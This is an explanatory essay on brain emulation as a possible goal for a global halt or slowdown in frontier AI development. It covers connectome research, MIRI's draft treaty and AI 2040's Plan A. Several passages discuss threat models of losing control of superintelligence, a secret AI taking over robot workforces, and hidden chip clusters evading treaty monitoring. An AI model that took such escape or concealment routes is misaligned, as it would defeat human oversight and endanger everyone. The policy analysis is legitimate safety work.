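# Brain Emulation as the Endgame of a Global Pause on Frontier AI

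## What brain emulation is and what a pause on AI would restrict

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means building a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces it closely enough to think and behave as that brain would. Some people who want a worldwide halt to advanced AI propose emulation as its goal. Governments would stop the race to superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks) long enough for scientists to first copy human minds into computers or enhance people in some other way. The proposal depends on neuroscience that has so far produced rough models of worms and flies, and on a kind of treaty that no government has signed.

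### From a brain to a running copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation only has to match the outputs of the thing it models, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would copy the diarist's style and opinions fairly well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory or report that it was gone.

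Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can in a living animal, and switch some of them on or off to see how the others respond. After the animal dies, they fix its brain chemically to preserve the structure, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes, which is slow. The result is the connectome, a complete map of the brain's neurons and the synapses that join them.

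A connectome alone cannot be run as a simulation. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault describes it as a large table of counts. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a plus or minus sign if researchers know whether the connection excites or inhibits. Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the table lacks the strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of the neurons at either end. Electron microscopy also shows little of the chemistry that would fill these gaps, such as which receptors are at a synapse. The functional model supplies the missing information through a set of equations that describe how neurons and synapses respond to signals and change over time.

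The simplest version in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each neuron has a voltage *V*, which drifts back toward a resting level and moves when signals arrive:

τ · dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, *V* resets, and a pulse travels to the neurons downstream. Simulating the neuron requires values for the time constant τ, the resting level, the threshold and the weight of every incoming synapse. Without these values, even a perfect scan of a human brain could not be run as a simulation.

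Researchers can fit the model's parameters to recordings from the same animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often compatible with many different parameter values, so they want more experiments that deliberately disturb neurons. Without recordings, researchers have to infer the parameters from anatomy, which leaves many undetermined. No present method can record every neuron in a living person, so a human functional model would have to rely heavily on animal work and on the molecules that survive in preserved tissue. The model also has to represent how synapses strengthen and weaken with experience. Without this, the emulation would be frozen, able to react but unable to learn or form lasting memories.

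The last step is to connect the emulation to a physical or simulated body, which sends it sensory signals and receives its motor signals. Researchers then compare the resulting behavior with the original animal's.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets minimum requirements for a brain emulation. The model must cover at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types, treat each neuron as at least a single point with its own dynamics, and run at the timescale of individual spikes. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, because how faithfully it matches the animal is a separate measurement.

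### Worms, flies, fish, mice and people

The table shows the scale of the problem. Neuron counts and volumes come mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the last column includes maps released in 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Largest wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ | Whole nervous system, about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Whole brain and nerve cord, male and female |
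| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 to 180,000, by different counts | 0.08 mm³ | Whole brain, in draft |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex |

The worm's example suggests that mapping a nervous system's wiring is not the hard part of emulating it. The worm's wiring has been public since 1986. By 2025, simulations that joined its nervous system to a virtual body could reproduce basic behaviors, but researchers had recorded only about half of its neurons at single-cell resolution and had not yet achieved a validated emulation.

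Most of the recent news is about the fruit fly. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult female's brain, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a crude running model. They gave every neuron the same parameters and set the strength of each connection to its synapse count times a single constant, positive for excitatory connections and negative for inhibitory ones. The model still predicted which neurons respond to sugar or to a touch on the antennae, and which circuits drive feeding and grooming. This is evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function, at least in an insect whose brain varies little between individuals. But the model arguably fails the minimum standard, because its cells differ only in their connections.

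In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of this model steering a virtual fly toward slices of banana. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and claimed 91 percent "behavior accuracy" without defining the measure. The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. The system runs in a loop of 15-millisecond steps. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model computes how that activity spreads. The software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body. Two are used for steering, one for forward speed, and others for grooming and feeding. Their activity sets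 the controls of a published virtual body, NeuroMechFly, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon's engineers used only a few, and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. They also attached a model of the visual system, but describe its activity as "decorative" because it barely influences what the simulated fly does. Hunger, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing, and Andregg acknowledges that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

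Neuroscientists objected most to the walking. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique from the same month, points out that the body model already had controllers for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to select one. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command like "go forward" into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

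Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington made a similar point with a hybrid model. Brunton's team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to the fly's body and trained an artificial network between the two to turn worm signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked like a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used the same kind of training, deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon Systems describes hand-set links and controllers that learned by imitation. The objection applies in either case, because the skill that viewers saw was mostly in the controllers. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Even Carboncopies, a group that works toward emulation, rejects the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

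One better test is to compare real wiring with random wiring. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with the exact layout of the fly's brain to move a virtual body, and it outperformed randomly wired networks. So the layout helps with movement, although a network trained for a task is still some way from being a copy of an animal.

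*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced in September a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fly, including the previously missing nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Hobbyists soon released demonstrations of it playing video games. Mineault examined these and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it was overtrained on a single track.

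In November, researchers from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented more serious work, a model that links each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that serve them. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that when the researchers cued the digital fly to walk left or right, the activity in its descending neurons resembled that in living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons in the model made the walking fly turn. These results allow the model's neural activity to be checked against a real fly's, which Eon's video could not do.

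The zebrafish larva may soon be the best animal for such checks, because it is transparent and researchers can watch most of its brain at work. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* recorded brain activity in a six-day-old fish as it behaved, then sectioned the same fish and mapped about 140,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues had called datasets with structure and function from one individual exceptionally rare. The Janelia dataset is still a draft, and proofreading it will take about 35 person-years. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) provides data on a second fish, with more than 180,000 cell bodies and molecular labels on some of them.

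Only part of the mouse brain has been mapped. Princeton University (2025) announced a map of one cubic millimeter of cortex, with more than half a billion connections, from a mouse that had watched video clips while a microscope recorded its neurons. By simple division, that is about 0.2 percent of the brain. According to the BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, a US program called BRAIN CONNECTS aims to map the whole mouse brain and to make a lower-resolution map of the human brain. Forrest Collman, who worked on the cubic millimeter map, told CNN in a story carried by KION that mapping a whole mouse brain was not yet feasible but might become so in three or four years.

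A human brain is some 1,500 times larger again. The Allen Institute, a leading brain-mapping center, considers it impossible to image a whole human brain with electron microscopy because of the data this would generate, and Januszewski and Jain call modeling one "out of reach". Teams have run networks of roughly human size on supercomputers, but these were tests of the hardware that used simplified neurons and did not reproduce any real person's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so the field's pace to date is weak evidence of what a government-scale effort could do.

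### The tools of a pause

A "pause" can mean either a halt or a slowdown. A halt is an enforced international stop to the development of more capable general AI. Under a slowdown, development continues at a limited pace. Both would probably use the same enforcement mechanisms, because both have to control chips and the people who know how to use them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a halt in full. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council. The draft first restricts training, the computation that produces an AI model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It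 bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is deliberately low, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train.

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are, so the draft prohibits any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and a monitored facility is a declared data center where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. A hidden cluster of sixteen, running at half that rate, could reach the draft's lower threshold, above which training must be monitored,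 in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach the upper threshold, above which training is banned.

Finding the chips is the laborious part. Scher and colleagues would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell whether a data center is running an existing model, which the draft permits, or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later do some of this checking.

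Chip rules alone would become less effective over time, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. So the draft also bans some AI research, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers among the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and as a last resort, action to disrupt a project. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would stay legal. A slowdown could keep most of these measures but set the thresholds higher, or raise them on a schedule.

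Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment (making an AI system's aims match what its makers or humanity intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored AI project. The conditions do not include emulation, and anyone who wants the halt for the sake of emulation would be adding a purpose to the draft.

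A pause agreed now would also begin with more advanced AI than existed when Scher and colleagues wrote MIRI's draft. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Working as agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, and the best models that anyone can download are only months behind. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt in place before AI could automate AI research. They warn that a later halt would require governments to control the running of AI models as well as their training, with more invasive measures than any in the draft.

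## The case for halting AI until people can be emulated or enhanced

MIRI's draft treaty would stop the race to superintelligence, but it includes no plan for making people better able to solve alignment during the halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would halt AI, use the time to produce smarter people, and have them work on alignment. Nobody at MIRI has published this as a full plan. The argument is scattered across a talk, footnotes, a web page attached to a book, interviews and forum posts, and its supporters disagree about how much of it depends on emulation.

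### The argument

Put together from those statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. Alignment is too hard for people as they are now. In the words of a footnote MIRI published in 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky believe people should not attempt it "at its current level of cognitive ability", meaning humanity's.
2. The first attempt at superintelligence must succeed. If it fails, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead."
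3. Engineered AI, meaning AI that people design or train and do not copy from a brain, cannot safely do the work for them. To solve alignment, "it needs to be smart enough to be dangerous", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
4. An emulated or enhanced person starts with human values. On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned".
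5. So governments should halt AI, and researchers should build better minds from human ones and let those minds solve alignment. Yudkowsky's shortest version, from an online comment, is "back off and augment".

Yudkowsky had given up on the current generation of researchers before he called for a halt. In an April 2022 post framed as an April Fool's joke, he said that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

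Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem can be solved, but that people cannot reliably tell a real solution from an attractive wrong one. Their example is alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from only believing that one knows, but alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves. Scientists still hold on to pet theories long after the evidence contradicts them. In most fields this does limited harm, because someone can try again after a failed experiment. If premise 2 is right, the builders of a superintelligence would have to know that their design works before they switch it on.

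Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want enhancement mostly to improve judgment. They imagine researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These researchers would notice when they were rationalizing, and their designs would work whenever they expected them to. They could still make plenty of mistakes, as long as they were not systematically overconfident. Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to argue that this is possible, because he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made the effect plain.

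Little evidence supports this step. Einstein's success shows that a very able person can find the right theory with few data, but not that such a person knows which of their theories are right. Einstein also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. If overconfidence is the main fault, better institutions might also correct some of it in unenhanced people.

Premise 3 responds to AI researchers who find alignment too hard and hope AI will do it for them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody has a set of known correct solutions to train such an AI on, or a way to check what it proposes. Scher and colleagues allow that automated alignment research might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but they expect early systems to be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones to be more dangerous. Plan A and Plan S, two proposals for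 a slowdown in which AI does the safety work, depend on premise 3 being wrong.

The claim about human values is most convincing for small changes. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind "modestly smarter" people with much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. These people would need to be able to design an aligned superintelligence, but would not have to become one. Yudkowsky and Soares still want the people chosen to be visibly altruistic, the enhancement to be slow, and the institution they work in to have well-designed incentives. They also accept that fear of a power grab is reasonable.

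Supporters of premise 4 often distinguish good behavior from good motives. A language model may give kind answers through internal processes that have nothing to do with kindness, and nobody knows what those processes would produce in a much more capable system. A kind person usually cares about others, at least somewhat, and a faithful emulation would inherit that. One objection is that anyone who refuses to trust a mind they cannot inspect should also refuse to trust a human with an IQ of 300. The case for a halt does not settle whether emulated people would stay safe once they were sped up or edited.

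### From a lead in a race to a halt

Anna Salamon gave an early version of the argument in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across all cognitive tasks.) Salamon gave the talk some time after the 2008 roadmap for emulation, which it recommends. Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs" because they would have human values, but also showed a slide of marching soldiers as a reminder that this has downsides.

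Salamon's talk is mainly about how emulation could provide more time to work on safety. She said the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building the atomic bomb. If a country with a similar lead in AI reached emulation first, and had enough hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than a brain, its four-year lead would give the emulations four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures, or four hundred years at a hundredfold speedup.

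Salamon saw another advantage in the speed of emulations. As computers improve, dangerous AI gets easier to build, and human researchers have to keep up. Emulations would run faster on faster computers, so from their point of view the hardware they were experimenting on would hardly get faster.

Salamon did not expect a world with emulations to be stable. Emulated researchers could build AGI faster than biological ones, so the emulation period would end either with AGI or with a lasting stop to the research. Salamon thought emulation would "probably" improve the odds of a good result, and was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive before AGI. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in each would also speed up AI modeled on the brain. An enforced halt on AI would be one way to make emulation arrive first, but Salamon did not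 propose one.

Yudkowsky proposed a halt in March 2023, but his proposal did not include emulation. An open letter had just asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and he declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. His article in TIME called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. It proposed a cap on the computing power used for training, which would fall as training methods became more efficient. Governments would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, though Yudkowsky did not expect them to adopt any of these measures.

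The article has no plan for what people should do during the moratorium. Yudkowsky guessed that making superintelligence safe could take at least half the sixty-odd years it had taken to reach the AI of 2023, which means three decades or more. He came closest to the later proposals when he suggested a possible exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, which he said he would drop if it complicated the ban.

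At the start of 2024, MIRI linked a halt on AI to human emulation in footnotes to an announcement of its new priorities. It would put policy and communications ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its researchers' median forecast put AGI nine years away. MIRI did not want a permanent ban, and said it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. But it thought a halt would be hard to end, since regulators might be unable to tell when it was safe to continue.

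According to MIRI's footnotes, Soares suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and pursue whole brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead. The risks would be far lower, success would be easier to recognize, and humanity could still have many of the near-term benefits of aligned AGI. MIRI then attributed the view in premise 1 to Soares and Yudkowsky, and added that smarter people should work out alignment. Uploading appears there only as an example of how to make people smarter. MIRI also noted that its staff had different levels of hope about the idea, so it would be wrong to call emulation MIRI's policy.

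A blunter statement of the whole proposal appears in the discussion that followed MIRI's announcement, though not in the announcement itself. A reader quoted the leading answer on a prediction market that Yudkowsky had set up about how AGI might turn out well. In that answer, the world prevents powerful AGI for long enough to develop intelligence augmentation, uploading "or some other pathway" out of danger. Traders were betting on all the pathways together, so the market's price is poor evidence about uploading in particular.

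In a January 2025 podcast interview, Yudkowsky again described human augmentation as the safer path. His book with Soares followed in September. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that, by default, the builders of superhuman AI will lose control of it.

### Emulation as the goal or as one route

By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were writing more about biology than about computers. Their web page on enhancement describes promising work in biotechnology and a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", but does not mention emulation. They call human enhancement the most promising option they know of for the time after a shutdown. They also say that it is only one of many examples and that it is very uncertain whether it would work. They want humanity to invest in several routes that do not involve AI.

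They are much firmer in saying that the AI companies have to shut down first. In their view, enhancement is not "a plan that can run alongside AI development", even if today's AI helps with the biology. A large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and could not do it during an arms race. People who dislike enhancement can still support the shutdown, and argue later about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidize it.

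The proposals that do make emulation the goal are mostly forum posts by individuals. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a speculative post whose author claims no expertise, proposes a method that needs no brain scan. Researchers would use chemistry simulations to model proteins, use those models to build models of cell parts and then whole cells, and finally simulate a nervous system as it develops from the embryo. The result would be a simulated human but not a copy of any particular person, so it would not be an emulation in the usual sense.

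The argument for starting at such a low level is that a useful emulation has to learn. Its neurons must form and prune connections as an adult's do, and a model that can simulate this might not need much more to simulate growth from the beginning. This seems optimistic, because development in the womb involves many processes that an adult brain never repeats.

The post's author is more open than most about the project's need for time. The author does not expect it to beat ordinary AI research to superintelligence, and thinks it would work only if governments paused that research "for a long time". At first the simulated people would work on alignment like any other researchers, without modifying themselves. Later they might make one volunteer slightly smarter while the others watched. A reader objected that a general pause on AI would also stop the biological AI that the project depends on,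 such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The author replied that the pause should cover only general-purpose models above some level of capability.

Another forum proposal is to delay AGI, build digital humans, and then improve them carefully. Its author thinks published neuroscience is already enough to reproduce how the brain works, which is hard to reconcile with the state of the worm and fly models. The author also expects the project to produce better AI algorithms, and wants strict controls to keep them from becoming public.

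Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which is the basis for Salamon's figure of four thousand years. Genetically enhanced people would take decades to grow up and would think at ordinary human speed. Some supporters of genetic enhancement see this slowness as an advantage, because nobody could quickly make a million copies of an enhanced person.

In another version of the case, the new minds do not have to solve alignment soon, or perhaps ever. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post on human intelligence amplification, points out that people want AGI for other things it could bring, such as cures for diseases, longer lives, cheap housing and abundant energy. Smarter humans could supply more of these, which would weaken the motive to build AGI. Soares makes a similar point about near-term benefits. Emulated scientists who worked ten times faster than ordinary ones would make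 it easier to keep doing without superintelligence. This could help a halt last, but only after emulation or enhancement had started to produce these benefits. In the early decades, the halt would have to rely on other reasons.

None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles makes emulation or enhancement a condition for ending the halt or a task for the countries that sign. Scher and colleagues gave the treaty unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Their suggested conditions for ending the halt concern alignment and misuse, and include expert consensus that alignment methods work. They add that world leaders might also want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. In an appendix, they sketch a scenario in which the world uses the halt to work on these problems, then builds superintelligence safely. The scenario does not include smarter humans. Scher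 and colleagues even list connectomics among the fields that the treaty might have to restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

Leaving enhancement out makes sense if the aim is to get as many governments as possible to sign. But it brings back the difficulty MIRI raised in 2024, because regulators would struggle to judge whether experts agree that alignment methods work. A working human emulation would be easier to recognize, though researchers haven't agreed how closely one must match the original. Even then, the emulation would show only that the new researchers existed, and somebody would still have to decide whether to believe their solution to alignment.

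### Starting before the halt

Salamon's multiplication can be adapted to a treaty. Suppose a halt lasts *H* years, the first emulations able to do research arrive *E* years after it begins, and each runs *s* times faster than a brain. Before the halt ends, each copy has this much time to think:

thinking time = *s* × (*H* − *E*)

No one has published this calculation as part of the proposal, and the numbers here are only illustrations. If a halt lasts 40 years and emulations run a hundred times faster than people, each copy gets 500 years of subjective time if emulations arrive in year 35, but none if they arrive in year 41. The formula assumes that the treaty allows emulations the chips they need and that they can learn, since they could not do research otherwise. It also overstates their advantage wherever the work depends on physical experiments, which would not speed up.

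Preparation should start early because the result depends sharply on *E*. If governments waited for a halt before expanding today's tiny field, they would spend the first years of the halt training people and building laboratories. In the example, starting that preparation five years sooner might bring the emulation forward from year 41 to year 36, and each copy would then have 400 years.

Starting early changes the outcome only if the halt is neither very short nor very long. If the work takes four decades, a five-year head start would not be enough to finish it during a ten-year halt, and if the halt held indefinitely, there would be time to build the field from nothing. People who argue for starting early tend to expect a halt between these extremes, one that is limited or fragile. The draft treaty gives them some reason to, because although its duration is unlimited, any country could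 withdraw on twelve months' notice. A country that withdrew would have to give up its large chip clusters, and the remaining parties could still act against it, but Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a bomb.

One objection is that the AI systems built just before a halt might speed up neuroscience so much that work done now would hardly matter. That is possible, but a government that let AI advance further to get better research tools would take on more of the risk the halt is meant to prevent. Trained staff, tissue banks and recordings from living animals would also still be useful to researchers who had those tools.

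Salamon's worry about brain-like AI is harder to answer. Before a halt, nothing would stop AI companies from using what emulation researchers learned about how brains compute. Early work on imaging and preserving brains is probably safer in this respect than early work on how neurons learn, because a wiring map without the rules that make it run is less useful to AI designers.

Money and political effort are limited too. A supporter of both causes could reasonably put nearly everything into winning the halt, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI race to kill everyone, enhanced or not, unless it stops. This is a good reason not to treat emulation research as a substitute for the halt, but a weaker reason to keep the field at its present size. A few hundred more neuroscientists would cost very little compared with what the AI industry spends, and few of them would otherwise be working to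 secure a halt.

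## The case for a slowdown in which AI does the safety work

Anyone who wants to halt AI until people are smarter has to assume that AI cannot safely do alignment research. The most detailed rival plan drops that assumption but keeps the international deal. Under this plan, the United States and China would slow AI development, hold AI capabilities at about the level of the best human experts for several years, and have vast numbers of AIs at that level work out how to align something smarter.

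*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out this plan year by year and calls it Plan A. The nonprofit was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an unchecked race ends in extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* has six named authors, including Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit. They describe Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

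### How Plan A would work

Plan A starts with much the same chip controls as MIRI's draft treaty. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the steps clearly in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though he speaks only for himself. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them into monitored facilities. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

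MIRI's draft would ban some research, whereas Plan A would make companies publish how they train their models and what experiments they run. The trained models and customers' conversations would stay secret. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that this openness would improve safety research and let outsiders see when a company was cutting corners. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single firm or president controlled the best AI.

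Publishing everything might also weaken companies' incentive to look for better algorithms, because they could not keep their discoveries to themselves. But according to a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

Computing power would build up during the deal. If the deal collapsed after some years, Kokotajlo expects that the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much. So the plan also calls for destroying data centers built since the deal if it breaks down. One idea is to put American data centers in places like Mongolia, where China could easily reach them.

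From the early 2030s, today's AI companies would train better models under a capability ceiling that both governments raised together. Around 2035, the companies would stop at the level of top human experts. If the AI systems had solved alignment by about 2040, people would give aligned AI control of things like nuclear weapons, while human governments kept making policy. Superintelligence would follow. Alexander says the 2040 date is partly for the sake of the story. If the aligned systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, he would give them that long.

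This is a slowdown only compared with the race the authors otherwise expect. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a dividend paid out of what the AI systems produce.

### Why its authors would keep building AI

The argument for Plan A begins with the dangers of going too slowly. Alexander worries that the deal will collapse, as arms control agreements have. Inspectors might also miss 1.5 percent of chips, which a secret project could use to gain a decisive lead after a little more than a decade. Cheating gets easier as training gets cheaper. A world without advanced AI would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer. Alexander concludes that the deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

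Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone probably could not solve alignment in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers could do it in a few years if they were as capable as people, thought a hundred times faster and were not deceiving anyone.

Salamon's multiplication for emulations also applies to AI researchers. At a hundredfold speed, a pause from 2035 to 2040 would give each one 500 years of thinking time, as much as an emulation would get at the same speed if it arrived in year 35 of a 40-year halt. Plan A would reach this total about ten years after the deal took full effect in 2030, and with a billion researchers instead of a few emulations. Nobody has published this comparison, and a billion researchers would duplicate much of each other's work. Still, speed and copying seem to be poor reasons to prefer emulations, because engineered AI has both and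 would probably be available much sooner. The advantage of emulations is that they would start with human values.

Some advocates of Plan A also think time matters less than the resources researchers have. In an online discussion of MIRI's draft, one argued that alignment researchers need capable models to study and plenty of computing power for experiments, and that a ban on AI research would slow them down too. A supporter of the halt replied that an international body could grant exceptions. If safety researchers needed to run a large experiment, independent experts could confirm the need and the body could supply the computers. That might work for a few experiments, but Plan A makes this kind of research the main activity under the deal.

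Plan A would also give governments and voters a reason to stay in it. It would bring cures and cheap goods in the 2030s, while enhanced people would need decades to supply them. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. But the growth would bring its own dangers. Alexander points out that if two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after a decade. Plan A therefore has to control economic growth as well as AI.

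### The shutdown its authors rank lower

*AI 2040* also sketches several alternatives to Plan A. In Plan B the United States sabotages Chinese AI, in Plan C it spends some of its lead on safety, and in Plan D it races. Plan S is an indefinite worldwide shutdown. It keeps AI capabilities frozen, so it does not depend on AI to do the safety work. *AI 2040* describes Plan S in much less detail than Plan A and leaves its ending open.

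They say the main downside of Plan S is that the deal "will probably break down eventually", after which the race would begin again. But they do not rank it far below Plan A. One of them told a reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better".

Readers found a weakness in how Plan S treats chips. A reader quoted a version under *AI 2040* in which chip factories keep expanding, slowly and under heavy regulation. The reader objected that the world could then have far more computing power when the shutdown ended, and a much faster race to superintelligence. It would be better to reduce the number of chips and ban research into more efficient ones.

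Another reader wanted governments to destroy many of the chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. The reader estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to save the deal. One of the authors thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried about secret projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might give a country a decisive advantage if hardly any other chips existed, whereas it would give little advantage in a world full of monitored data centers.

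The reader had two good answers. Chips seem to wear out after about five years, and a secret project could not easily replace them. Also, a secret AI under Plan A might take over an enormous existing robot workforce, whereas after dismantling it would have to build one without anyone noticing. Dismantling therefore answers much of the authors' main objection to a shutdown. Another participant replied that the deal would still achieve much less than Plan A if AI neither advanced nor did much useful work while it lasted. Whether that is true depends on what else people would do with the time.

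### What people would do with the time

One reader asked why Plan S did not include human enhancement. An author answered that the shorter scenarios had less detail and that the subject would provoke hostility. The author also thought enhancement mattered less than its supporters believe. Better public debate, reliable lie detectors or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe could also leave the world better prepared in a few decades. Enhancement might even do harm, if brilliant children grew up to join the race for superintelligence and sped it up.

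The reader thought nearly all these alternatives were much weaker, and suspected that the real disagreement was about how hard alignment is. In the reader's view, humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. As the reader understood it, the authors preferred Plan A partly because they did not see what people would do differently with the extra decades. The reader replied that people would pursue enhancement. One suggestion was to upload some wise people, run them at high speed and trust them to prevent superintelligence while everyone else got the chance to follow.

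The author replied that enhancement would take too long, because raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points, would be almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely within 60. The author also noted that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent, and they are racing. This second point is a good argument against assuming that smarter people will be more cautious. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to choose people for their altruism as well as their ability. The time estimate is for the whole population, and a few hundred researchers could be enhanced or emulated without waiting for everyone else.

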